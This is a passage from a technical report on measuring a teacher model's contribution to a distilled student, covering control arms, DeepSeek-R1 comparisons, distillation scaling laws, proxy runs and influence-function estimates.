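Before fine-tuning, a model can fail a test for trivial reasons, such as putting its answer in the wrong format. If a better prompt could fix this, crediting the teacher with the fix would exaggerate its contribution. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) therefore includes two controls that involve no training. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, had to turn a news article into a structured record with a short summary and several labels. The main teacher was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Chaganti fine-tuned the student on 401 of the teacher's outputs, without the reasoning, using three seeds, and tested it on 93 other articles. Three language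 models from families other than the teacher's and the student's judged the summaries against a checklist.

The distilled student beat the untuned student by 16.8 points when the untuned student's output was restricted to correctly formatted records. The lead fell to 4.9 points when the prompt included two or three worked examples, so the examples closed most of the gap without any fine-tuning. This control works only if the teacher did not write the examples, since otherwise both students' scores depend on the teacher's outputs.

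### Human answers and the student's own

A control arm trained on human answers tests whether the training text had to come from a model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that students trained on a strong teacher's outputs consistently outperform those trained on human-written data, but it compares its distilled students' scores with those of other models, not with those of a human-data arm. DeepSeek thinks human solutions often leave out the steps where a person reflects on and checks an idea. If so, part of the difference between the arms comes from the length and style of the answers, not from the teacher's superior ability. Asking human experts to write out their false starts and checks would make the comparison fairer but would be expensive.

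Cost is much less of an obstacle when the student trains on its own answers. The student attempts each problem several times, a program discards the wrong attempts, and the student trains on the rest. This arm gets the same problems as the teacher arm and about as much practice, in a format the student already uses. Any remaining advantage of the teacher's answers must come from something in them that the student could not produce. However, this arm has no correct answers to the problems the student never solves. An analyst can restrict both arms to the problems that both models solve, or count the teacher's wider coverage as part of its contribution.

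Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) describe a control of this kind in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They work for CTGT, an AI vendor that markets to the finance industry. They started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one arm, they trained the model on continuations written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger Chinese model. In the other, the model received hints about its own mistakes, wrote corrected continuations and was trained on those. They report that the self-taught model matched the DeepSeek-taught one on financial reasoning with every seed, and that the resulting model scored 83.61 percent on the FinanceReasoning benchmark.

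On that evidence, training on DeepSeek V4 Flash's text improved the student, but the teacher's contribution was about zero compared with self-training with hints. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it promotes the self-taught model. The self-training arm also used information that the student did not generate alone, since someone or something had to know where the mistakes were to provide the hints. Similar results in the two arms support a contribution near zero only if the interval around the difference is narrow.

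Yu and colleagues used the same arms to test whether the student also picked up an unwanted behaviour, censorship. They wrote pairs of similar questions, one sensitive in China and one not, and had four language models score the censorship in each answer from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher on the sensitive questions than on the others. The gap was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and −1.4 for the version trained on DeepSeek's answers. The training text was about finance, so the result may not hold for a student trained on a wider range of the teacher's answers.

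### Another teacher

Swapping one teacher for another is a form of the replacement counterfactual that separates what this particular teacher contributed from what any competent teacher would have contributed.

Chaganti compared the 8-billion-parameter reasoning teacher with an instruction-tuned teacher of the same size, using the same recipe and seeds. Students of the instruction-tuned teacher wrote summaries no better than those of the untuned model. Chaganti concludes that the gain came from the first teacher being a reasoning model, not from its size. The control does rule out size, but the teachers also differed in their training data. Both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one distilled by DeepSeek and the other instruction-tuned by Meta. About a quarter of DeepSeek's data had nothing to do with reasoning and included examples of writing, and those examples could explain the better summaries.

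The teachers also had different strengths. A third student, trained through a commercial service that used a 120-billion-parameter teacher and generated extra data, gave more varied labels. On the 22 test articles that consisted only of short excerpts, students of the instruction-tuned teacher stayed faithful to the source 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for students of the reasoning teacher. Chaganti treats this difference as suggestive, not as a finding, because the subgroup is so small. For some labels, results varied so much between seeds that the range across seeds was a better guide to the uncertainty than the calculated intervals.

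How researchers filter the data can bias a comparison between teachers. Some keep only the problems that both teachers solved, so that the training sets differ just in the quality of the reasoning. Kajitsuka and colleagues object that this removes two advantages of a stronger teacher, which solves more problems and harder ones. In their own puzzle experiments, the filter made students worse overall and hurt students of the stronger teachers most. The filter is reasonable for studying how students learn from different styles of reasoning, but it is wrong for measuring what a developer gained from access to a teacher, because the developer would have used everything the teacher got right.

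### Reinforcement learning instead of a teacher

For capabilities that a program can check, a developer without a teacher would probably use reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares this approach with training on a teacher's outputs, using the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared for R1.

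| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher on all four tests. Its lead on the AIME is still 23.3 points when a majority vote over 64 attempts decides each answer, so it was not merely more consistent. A difference of that size is unlikely to be chance, although DeepSeek reports only one run of each arm and the AIME has just 30 problems. The 2.7-point lead on MATH-500 is less certain, and both models scored above 90, which left little room for a larger difference.

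Among other mismatches, the fine-tuned model had no reinforcement learning afterwards, which DeepSeek says could have raised its scores substantially. The experiment therefore does not compare reinforcement learning alone with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which is the comparison a developer would want when deciding whether to use a teacher.

The training problems and the teachers also differed. An intermediate version of R1 wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, and much of the rest came from DeepSeek-V3 or its training data. The table therefore measures the contribution of the whole dataset, not only of R1's own outputs.

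The two arms also used different amounts of computing power. The reinforcement learning arm generated and learned from 512 attempts per step, or more than 5 million in total. The fine-tuning arm trained on about 4.3 billion tokens two or three times. Fine-tuning almost certainly took less computing power for anyone who already had the data. But producing R1-Zero, the examples and R1 took 147,000 GPU hours on top of pretraining, and the comparison leaves all of that out.

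DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe may also not have been the best for a model of this size. The resulting model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already released, which suggests that the control arm was respectable for its time. Recipes have improved since, so 25.6 points would be a poor estimate of what a developer would lose today by training without the teacher's outputs.

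### How later training changes the difference

A difference that exists just after fine-tuning may shrink, grow or change sign during reinforcement learning.

Two of DeepSeek's own models come close to showing this because they were trained from the same base. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while R1 was first fine-tuned on the few thousand examples derived from R1-Zero and then had a first round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores that allow a comparison of the two paths before and after that round.

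| Test | Base model | Base + examples | Difference before RL | Base + RL (R1-Zero) | Base + examples + RL | Difference after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 59.0 | +43.4 | 77.9 | 74.0 | −3.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 71.7 | +13.1 | 46.6 | 72.0 | +25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 64.4 | 74.1 | +9.7 | 68.9 | 83.8 | +14.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 17.8 | −2.3 | 30.3 | 28.2 | −2.1 |

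(RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

On the AIME, the examples appeared to contribute 43 points when measured right after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on them scored slightly lower than R1-Zero, which had not seen them, so rewards for correct answers were evidently enough to teach the base model the same skill. On instruction following, the examples' measured contribution nearly doubled after reinforcement learning. The model trained on them kept its score, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made R1-Zero worse than the base model.

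R1-Zero and R1 differed in more than the examples. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt for much of the last part, whereas the limit in R1's first round was 32,768. R1 also received a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance when DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model. These differences may explain the 3.9-point deficit on the AIME. The examples also came from R1-Zero, so a developer could not have made them without first running R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. None of this is likely to account for a swing of 47 points.

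R1 then went through another round of fine-tuning, on the 800,000 examples, and 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 79.8 on the AIME and 83.3 on IF-Eval. By then, too much had changed to tell whether any of its lead over R1-Zero came from the first few thousand examples.

Reinforcement learning can also magnify a small initial advantage. In DeepSeek's algorithm, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and the reward for each attempt counts only in comparison with the group's average. If all 16 attempts fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

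1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

Suppose teacher data raises a student's success rate on hard problems from 1 to 20 percent. Just after fine-tuning, the teacher data has contributed 19 points. But the share of problems the student can learn from in further training has also risen, from about 15 to 97 percent. If the developer has a limited number of training steps, the final gap between students trained with and without the teacher data could be much larger than 19 points.

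A weak student may need a teacher to get started where a stronger one does not, and DeepSeek's early failures may be an example. DeepSeek first tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. It succeeded only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Size was not the only obstacle, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, did improve later.

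The sixth step of the procedure therefore matters a lot, and it often takes the most compute. To find out what Kimi K2.5's examples contributed to the finished Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab would have to repeat all of Inkling's reinforcement learning at least once without them.

### Scaling laws for distillation

A developer that cannot repeat a large training run may be able to predict its result with a scaling law, a formula that is fitted to many smaller runs and estimates a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits one for distillation in the narrow sense, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities during pretraining. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 512 billion tokens.

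Let S be the student's loss after distillation, T the teacher's loss, and U the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The student has N parameters and trains on D tokens. The law is

S = T + T^(−c) · [1 + (T / dU)^(1/f)]^(−gf) · (A/N^a + B/D^b)^h,

where the other letters are positive constants estimated from the runs. The contribution, measured in loss, is U − S. An ordinary scaling law, which Busbridge and colleagues also fitted, supplies U, so two formulas do the work of the two arms.

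The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so S approaches T and a very capable student ends up matching its teacher. A better teacher has a lower T, which reduces the first term. But it also raises T^(−c), which reflects that a small student finds a very good teacher harder to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it may explain why Mistral's stronger model was a worse teacher in pretraining. In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

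Whether distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute depends on what compute is counted. The student's training always counts, but the total may also include running the teacher on every token to get its probabilities, and training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, so a teacher in this setting reduces the training a student needs but doesn't improve it beyond what enough ordinary training could achieve. If the total includes training the teacher, and the teacher has no other use, ordinary training is always better.

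Applying that conclusion to reasoning traces would require further evidence. In these experiments, the teacher and the student learned from the same kind of web text, so ordinary training could eventually teach the student whatever the teacher knew. Long worked solutions may be so rare in ordinary text that training on more of it would be a poor substitute for the teacher's traces. The law also predicts loss on web text, not scores on coding or mathematics tests, and it does not cover later reinforcement learning.

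Its precision is also limited. The predictions are within about 1 percent of the observed losses, or 0.023 for a loss of 2.3. An analyst who subtracts one prediction from another can't reliably measure a contribution much smaller than that.

### Small runs as stand-ins

Running the ablation on a large model is expensive, so researchers usually run it on a small one, called a proxy, and assume that the result carries over. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested that assumption for pretraining data. They trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets. Six of the datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms chose the other four. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

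The small proxy models generally tracked the large model. Those with 57 million parameters did so closely, although their training took 175 times less computing power. This held even on tests where they did no better than guessing, since the loss can reflect slight improvements that do not yet produce correct answers. An analyst should therefore compare proxies by their loss on correct answers rather than by their scores. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less computing power, tracked the large model well on four of the test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the question-answering sets.

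Picking individual documents was more demanding. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to fall once a proxy's training used only about a quarter as much computation as the large model's. Data chosen with any of the proxies was still much better than randomly chosen data.

These results are more encouraging for detecting whether teacher data helped than for measuring how much. A high correlation means that datasets tend to rank in the same order at both model sizes, but the effect in the large model could still be half or twice as big as in the small one. To estimate its size, the analyst has to train both small and large models on several datasets and work out how differences between the small models translate into differences between the large ones. The ten datasets also differed from each other far more than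 a training set differs from the same set with a few percent of its text removed, and a proxy that can distinguish Wikipedia from web pages may not detect a change that small. 760 million parameters is also tiny compared with the models in dispute.

A further difficulty with distillation is that what a student learns from a teacher depends on the student's own ability. A weaker teacher can be better for a small student while a stronger one is better for a large student, an effect called the capacity gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues saw signs of this in 8 of the 11 puzzle tasks where distillation worked with their 14- and 72-billion-parameter teachers, but in only 2 of 10 with their other pair of teachers. When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students were at least as good as the other's. A proxy run could therefore misrank two teachers of similar ability, but is less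 likely to when one is clearly better.

Reinforcement learning is harder still to study at small scale. If the proxy is too weak to learn from rewards alone, the control arm fails and the teacher appears indispensable, even though a larger student might have learned without it, as DeepSeek's did on the AIME. The best protection is to run the ablation at three or four sizes and compare the differences. If the teacher's contribution stays steady as the student grows, it is reasonable to extrapolate to a student a few times larger. If the contribution falls quickly with size, the smallest run gives little more than an upper limit on what the teacher contributes to a larger student.

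## Influence functions: predicting the effect of removal without retraining

Every ablation needs at least one extra training run. An influence function is a formula that estimates the result of such a run from the finished student's parameters and its training data, so the analyst doesn't have to train a second student.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, credit them to work by Jaeckel, Hampel and Cook in the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning to trace a model's predictions back to the training examples behind them.

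### The formula

Training a model means choosing the parameters that make its average loss as low as possible. Let θ stand for the full list of parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. With n examples, training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(z, θ), summed over all n examples.

The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the quantity rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum of the average loss, every number in its gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. The Hessian, H, is a square table of the rates at which each number in that gradient changes as each parameter changes. It measures the curvature of the loss, which matters because a small change to the training data can move the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where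 it curves steeply.

The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Give one example z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε L(z, θ).
2. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero, so the only pull on the parameters is ε times the gradient of L(z, θ).
3. The parameters move until the average loss pulls back equally hard. If they move by a small amount d, its gradient grows from zero to about H d. The pulls cancel when H d = −ε grad L(z, θ), which gives d = −ε H⁻¹ grad L(z, θ). The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, undoes multiplication by H, just as dividing by 5 undoes multiplying by 5.
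4. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹ grad L(z, θ).
5. Choose a capability measure f, a number that depends on the parameters. To turn the shift into a change in f, multiply each parameter's shift by the matching number in the gradient of f, and add up the products. A dot stands for this operation.

To remove a set S, such as all the teacher data, add up the results for its members:

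change in f ≈ (1/n) Σ grad f · H⁻¹ grad L(z, θ), summed over every example z in S.

The teacher data's contribution to f is this change with its sign reversed. No second training run is necessary because the analyst computes H and all the gradients at the trained student's parameters. However, the formula is exact only for a tiny change in an example's weight. Removing the example entirely is a larger change, and the formula estimates its effect by linear extrapolation.

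### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and outputs it. It trains on 100 numbers, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the numbers. If 80 of the numbers come from humans and equal 0, and the other 20 come from the teacher and equal 1, the trained model outputs 0.2.

The gradient of the loss on one number is θ − x, so for each teacher number it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. That gradient rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so H is 1. The measure f is the output itself, so its gradient is also 1. The formula therefore predicts a change of (1/100) × 20 × (−0.8) = −0.16. The actual change would be −0.20, because a model trained on only the remaining 80 zeros would output 0.

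| Teacher numbers out of 100 | Output | True fall after removal | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

In this model, the estimate falls short of the true effect by a proportion equal to the share of the data removed. When one number in a hundred is removed, which is the kind of removal the method was designed for, the estimate is only 1% too low. When the teacher supplied half the data, the estimate misses half the effect. As the teacher's share rises above half, the predicted effect shrinks while the true effect grows.

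The shortfall arises because H describes the curvature with all 100 numbers present. Removing the teacher's 20 leaves 80 and lowers the curvature, so the same pull moves the parameter further. Dividing the total pull of 16 by 80 instead of 100 gives 0.20, the right answer. This correction, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed data, is a single Newton step. Koh, Ang and colleagues prove that it is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

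The formula fails if the teacher wrote all of the data. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the formula predicts that removing everything would change nothing. DeepSeek's distilled students are close to this case, because DeepSeek's own models wrote most of their fine-tuning examples. Training usually stops short of the minimum, so the estimate for such a student would not be exactly zero, but it would mostly reflect how far from the minimum training stopped. The student before fine-tuning is a much better control, and its capabilities can be measured directly.

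The error changes direction when an analyst starts with a student trained without the teacher data and estimates the effect of adding it. For a student trained on 80 zeros, the formula predicts that adding 20 ones would raise the output by 0.25, but the true rise is 0.20. Koh and colleagues note the same reversal in general terms.

### When the removed data is a large group

A teacher's data is usually a large group, often much more than 1 percent of the training data at the stage where the developer used it. In the 100-number model, an analyst could correct the estimate by dividing it by the share of data that remains. In a real model, the relevant share is that of the curvature, which differs from one capability to another. Koh and colleagues derive the correction for a simple classifier when the removed examples are identical copies. The correction is large when few of the remaining examples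 constrain the parameters in the same direction as the copies. If a teacher wrote 5 percent of the training data but nearly all of the hard mathematics, the estimate for mathematics could therefore fall short of the true effect by far more than 5 percent.

Koh and colleagues also measured the errors on real data. They trained logistic regression models, simple classifiers with a single best solution, on five datasets that included spam emails and hospital records. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the examples. They filled most of the groups with similar examples to stress-test the formula. They then compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect of retraining without it.

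The formula ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but it usually underestimated the effect of removing them. Koh and colleagues suggest that the estimate could serve as an approximate lower bound in practice, which would help an accuser who wants to show that a student model gained at least a certain amount. But the pattern did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example, and Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton step had opposite signs. The underestimation is a pattern seen in some datasets, so a court should not treat the estimate as a guaranteed minimum.

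One of their case studies resembles a distillation dispute because it groups the data by author. Crowdworkers wrote sentences for MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 training examples for judging whether one sentence agrees with another. Koh and colleagues estimated how each worker's examples affected the model's test loss. The rank correlation between these estimates and the results of retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9 percent of the total, and retraining without them worsened the model's overall test performance, as the formula had estimated. But across all the workers, the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence, which is another reason to distrust counts of exchanges between a developer and a teacher.

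Overlap between sources causes a separate problem. The formula scores a group by adding its members' scores, so its estimate for two teachers together is always the sum of its estimates for each. In the invented example, removing teacher A's data costs 4 points, removing teacher B's costs 2 and removing both costs 22. An additive formula that got the first two right would predict 6 for the third. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that additivity comes from the straight-line approximation and that the effects of actual retraining need not add up. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how a small language model learns grammar, warns that influence functions may miss redundancy when only the removal of a whole group has a measurable effect.

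Of the proposed corrections, a Newton step for the whole group is the most accurate, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take a Newton step for each example separately and add up the results, which took little more computation than the ordinary formula in the models they tested. Their method was much more accurate than the ordinary formula on five classification datasets when they removed up to 5 percent of the examples. The improvement was largest where the ordinary formula did worst, in models with about as many parameters as examples or more. But the method relies on the removed examples having little in common. In the 100-number model it predicts a fall of 0.1616, barely better than the ordinary formula's 0.16, because each teacher number's correction ignores the other 19.

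Heo and colleagues instead add a term for every pair of examples in the group that reflects whether the two affect f in similar ways. On six combinations of datasets and small models, their estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better than the ordinary estimates did. However, their correction accounts for curvature in f and does not change the estimated shift in the parameters. In the 100-number model f has no curvature, so the prediction would stay at 0.16.

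Even an accurate total can mislead. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) notes that a total near zero may mean either that every example had a weak effect or that large effects cancelled out. For example, a teacher's worked solutions might raise f while its short chat answers lower it by as much. An analyst should therefore report the positive and negative parts of the total separately, or divide the teacher data by type and estimate each type's effect.

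### What fails in a neural network

Logistic regression suits the formula because training ends at a single lowest point. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) observe in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption. A large network can reach an equally low loss with many different parameter settings, which makes the loss flat in some directions. Inverting H would then mean dividing by zero, so the formula has no answer. Developers also stop training before the minimum, to save computing power or avoid overfitting. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions, where the formula would move the parameters the wrong way.

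Damping is the usual remedy for flat directions. The analyst adds a small constant, λ, to each entry on the diagonal of H, which increases the curvature in every direction by λ. This makes H invertible but changes the predicted effect. In the 100-number model with λ = 0.1, the predicted fall shrinks from 0.16 to 0.16/1.1, or about 0.145.

To handle downward curvature, analysts replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters and keeps only the curvature from the loss. For commonly used losses, that curvature is never negative, so the damped matrix always has an inverse.

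A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by computing only H⁻¹ grad f, the single list of numbers the formula needs. An iterative method can approximate this list by repeatedly multiplying other lists by H. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. Scoring a training example then takes only that example's gradient and one dot product. But the iteration may need thousands of steps, and the analyst has to run it again for each new f.

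Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) needs less computation because it approximates the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert. It ignores the interactions between layers of the network, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of the signal entering that weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. K-FAC assumes that these two quantities vary independently, so it can replace the layer's matrix with two far smaller ones, one for the incoming signals and one for the gradients at the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total.

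The independence assumption is false in general, since inputs that produce strong signals may also produce large errors. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) partly compensates for this. It keeps the directions in which K-FAC measures curvature but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the data.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested these approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. More accurate approximations of the curvature consistently gave better attributions, and the errors that EK-FAC corrects caused most of the loss in attribution quality. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with language models and compressed gradients, found no clear improvement from the same correction. It is therefore worth checking whether an estimate for a particular student changes with the approximation.

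### A different question from the one retraining answers

Even a perfect inverse would not make the formula agree with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, break the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original untrained parameters, while the formula considers small moves away from the trained ones.
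- Damping holds the parameters near their trained values.
- If training stopped early, part of what changes on retraining is just the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extends a straight line where the true response is curved.
- The method for inverting the Hessian is approximate.

Bae and colleagues removed single examples from the training data of a range of models and found that the first three parts made up most of the discrepancy in neural networks. Those three parts arise because influence functions estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining without the example. Only the last two are errors in calculating that quantity.

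The formula approximates a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the result of retraining. To compute this function, one starts from the trained student and increases its loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training data. On five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the formula's predictions had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and of 0.81 to 0.99 with the response function.

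Koh and Liang's original evidence fits this account. For logistic regression, their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. For a neural network, they removed each example and continued training from the existing parameters, which is closer to what the formula describes than retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues argue that the response function is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that it usefully leaves out the effect of extra training. Their argument is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but the response function is less helpful for measuring a teacher's contribution, which is defined by what the student would have been without the teacher data.

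Suppose a student learned to check its own work from a teacher's solutions. It might never have acquired the habit if it had trained without them. But if the developer continued training the finished student on everything else, that data might do nothing to remove the habit. The formula is closer to this continued training than to retraining without the solutions, so its estimate of their contribution could be close to zero. It could also underestimate the contribution when the student has learned the teacher's text very thoroughly. The student then gives nearly every token a high probability, so the gradients on that text are tiny and, with damping, so is the predicted effect.

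Influence estimates become less accurate as the removed group grows. In the 100-number model, the response function (without damping) agrees with retraining, so the estimate falls short only because it extends a straight line. In a neural network, an estimate for a large body of teacher data has that error as well as the error from approximating the response function instead of retraining. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed a larger percentage of the data.

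An analyst should therefore ask what a published accuracy figure was measured against. Heo and colleagues compare their group estimates with actual retraining, while Choi and colleagues compare theirs with the response function. A high score against the response function does not show that the estimate would match an ablation.

### Running the calculation on a model with 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to four Anthropic language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The measure f was the log-probability that the model gives to a particular completion of a prompt.

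They fitted the EK-FAC approximation once per model, only for the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters. The calculation treats the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, as fixed. For the largest models, they split each layer's matrix into further blocks to save memory. They could then compute (G + λI)⁻¹ grad f for a new completion by matrix multiplication, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and I is the identity matrix. EK-FAC matched the response function about as well as the iterative method and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several measures to process.

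That left the gradients of the training examples. Computing them for the whole pretraining set would cost as much as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that for every completion. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- They used a keyword search to pick the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and completion, and scored only those. This is cheap, but it hides any influence from text that makes a similar point in other words.
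- They compressed the lists for many completions so that hundreds fitted in memory together, then computed each training gradient once and used it for all of them. The compression introduced negligible error. With this method they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens.

If the developer kept good records, an analyst of distillation already knows which examples came from the teacher and doesn't have to search for them. The formula is additive, so the analyst can add up the gradients of all the teacher data, apply the inverse once, and take a dot product with grad f for each capability. DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled students on 4.3 billion tokens, which is comparable to the amount of text that Grosse and colleagues scanned.

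Influence functions save less compute than they seem to. Computing gradients on the teacher data takes about as much work as one pass of training on it, and fitting the curvature adds to that. If one teacher's text was used only in fine-tuning, repeating that stage without the text may take little more compute and gives a far more trustworthy answer. Influence functions make more sense when the teacher's text is in the pretraining data, where an ablation would mean pretraining again, or when the analyst wants to compare hundreds of subsets.

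Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to pretrained models, and they call extending it to pretraining followed by fine-tuning an important open direction. This gap is serious for distillation because the formula assumes that the final parameters minimise one average loss over all the data. A student that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning ends with parameters that minimise none of the separate losses. An analyst can apply the formula just after fine-tuning, but the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning would have changed the difference, as it did with DeepSeek's early examples.

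Grosse and colleagues also expect the method to miss abrupt changes in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If long worked solutions abruptly teach a student model a new way of reasoning, a linear approximation around the finished model is unlikely to detect it.

### Replacing the benchmark score

The formula uses the gradient of f, so f must change smoothly with the parameters. But an ordinary benchmark score jumps whenever an answer flips between right and wrong. A tiny change in the parameters usually flips no answers, so the gradient is zero and the formula would give every training example a contribution of zero.

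Analysts therefore use a smooth substitute, most often the log-probability of the correct answer. *DsDm* (2024), a study of how to select training data, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer and averages the totals over the test questions. If that average rises by 0.1, the model has become about 10.5 percent more likely to produce the correct answer to a typical question, since e^0.1 is about 1.105.

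However, this substitute can't be read as benchmark points. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes how a multiple-choice score is computed from the log-probability of the correct option. Scoring converts this to a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the other options, and counts the question as right only if the correct option comes first. Each step discards or adds information. Suppose that removing the teacher data would lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.35 to 0.30, and that of the strongest wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.25. The teacher data then raised the log-probability of the correct answer but turned a right answer on the benchmark into a wrong one.

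For multiple-choice tests, a better f is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. Sindlinger and colleagues use this kind of contrast to separate what a model learned about a particular fact or grammar rule from everything else that makes a sentence likely. They also cite evidence that the ordinary loss tends to pick out training examples related to a test question's general topic, and can miss those that taught the specific trait of interest.

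Long reasoning problems are harder because many different solutions are correct, and the analyst has to choose whose text to score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) scores models on solutions written by experts, averaging over several experts where possible. It found that scoring only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution worked better than scoring all of it. In a distillation study, the choice of who writes the solutions can decide the result. If the teacher wrote them, a student trained on its outputs will assign them high probability partly because it has learned the teacher's phrasing, and the analyst will overestimate the teacher's contribution. Human solutions could create the opposite bias. The safest reference solutions come from several authors, none of them the teacher or a closely related model.

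An analyst can avoid reference solutions by using the student's expected success rate over many sampled attempts. This rate changes smoothly with the parameters, because each attempt's probability does, and it is in the same units as the benchmark. The analyst can estimate its gradient as in reinforcement learning, by averaging the gradients of the attempts' log-probabilities, weighted according to whether each attempt succeeded. The estimate is very noisy on problems that the student almost always or almost never solves.

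To convert a change in any of the log-probability measures into benchmark points, the analyst has to plot that measure against the benchmark score for a range of related models and read the answer from the curve. A change that moves the score by several points when the student is close to the line between right and wrong on many questions may not move it at all when the student already answers nearly everything correctly.

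## Other attribution methods and how to choose one

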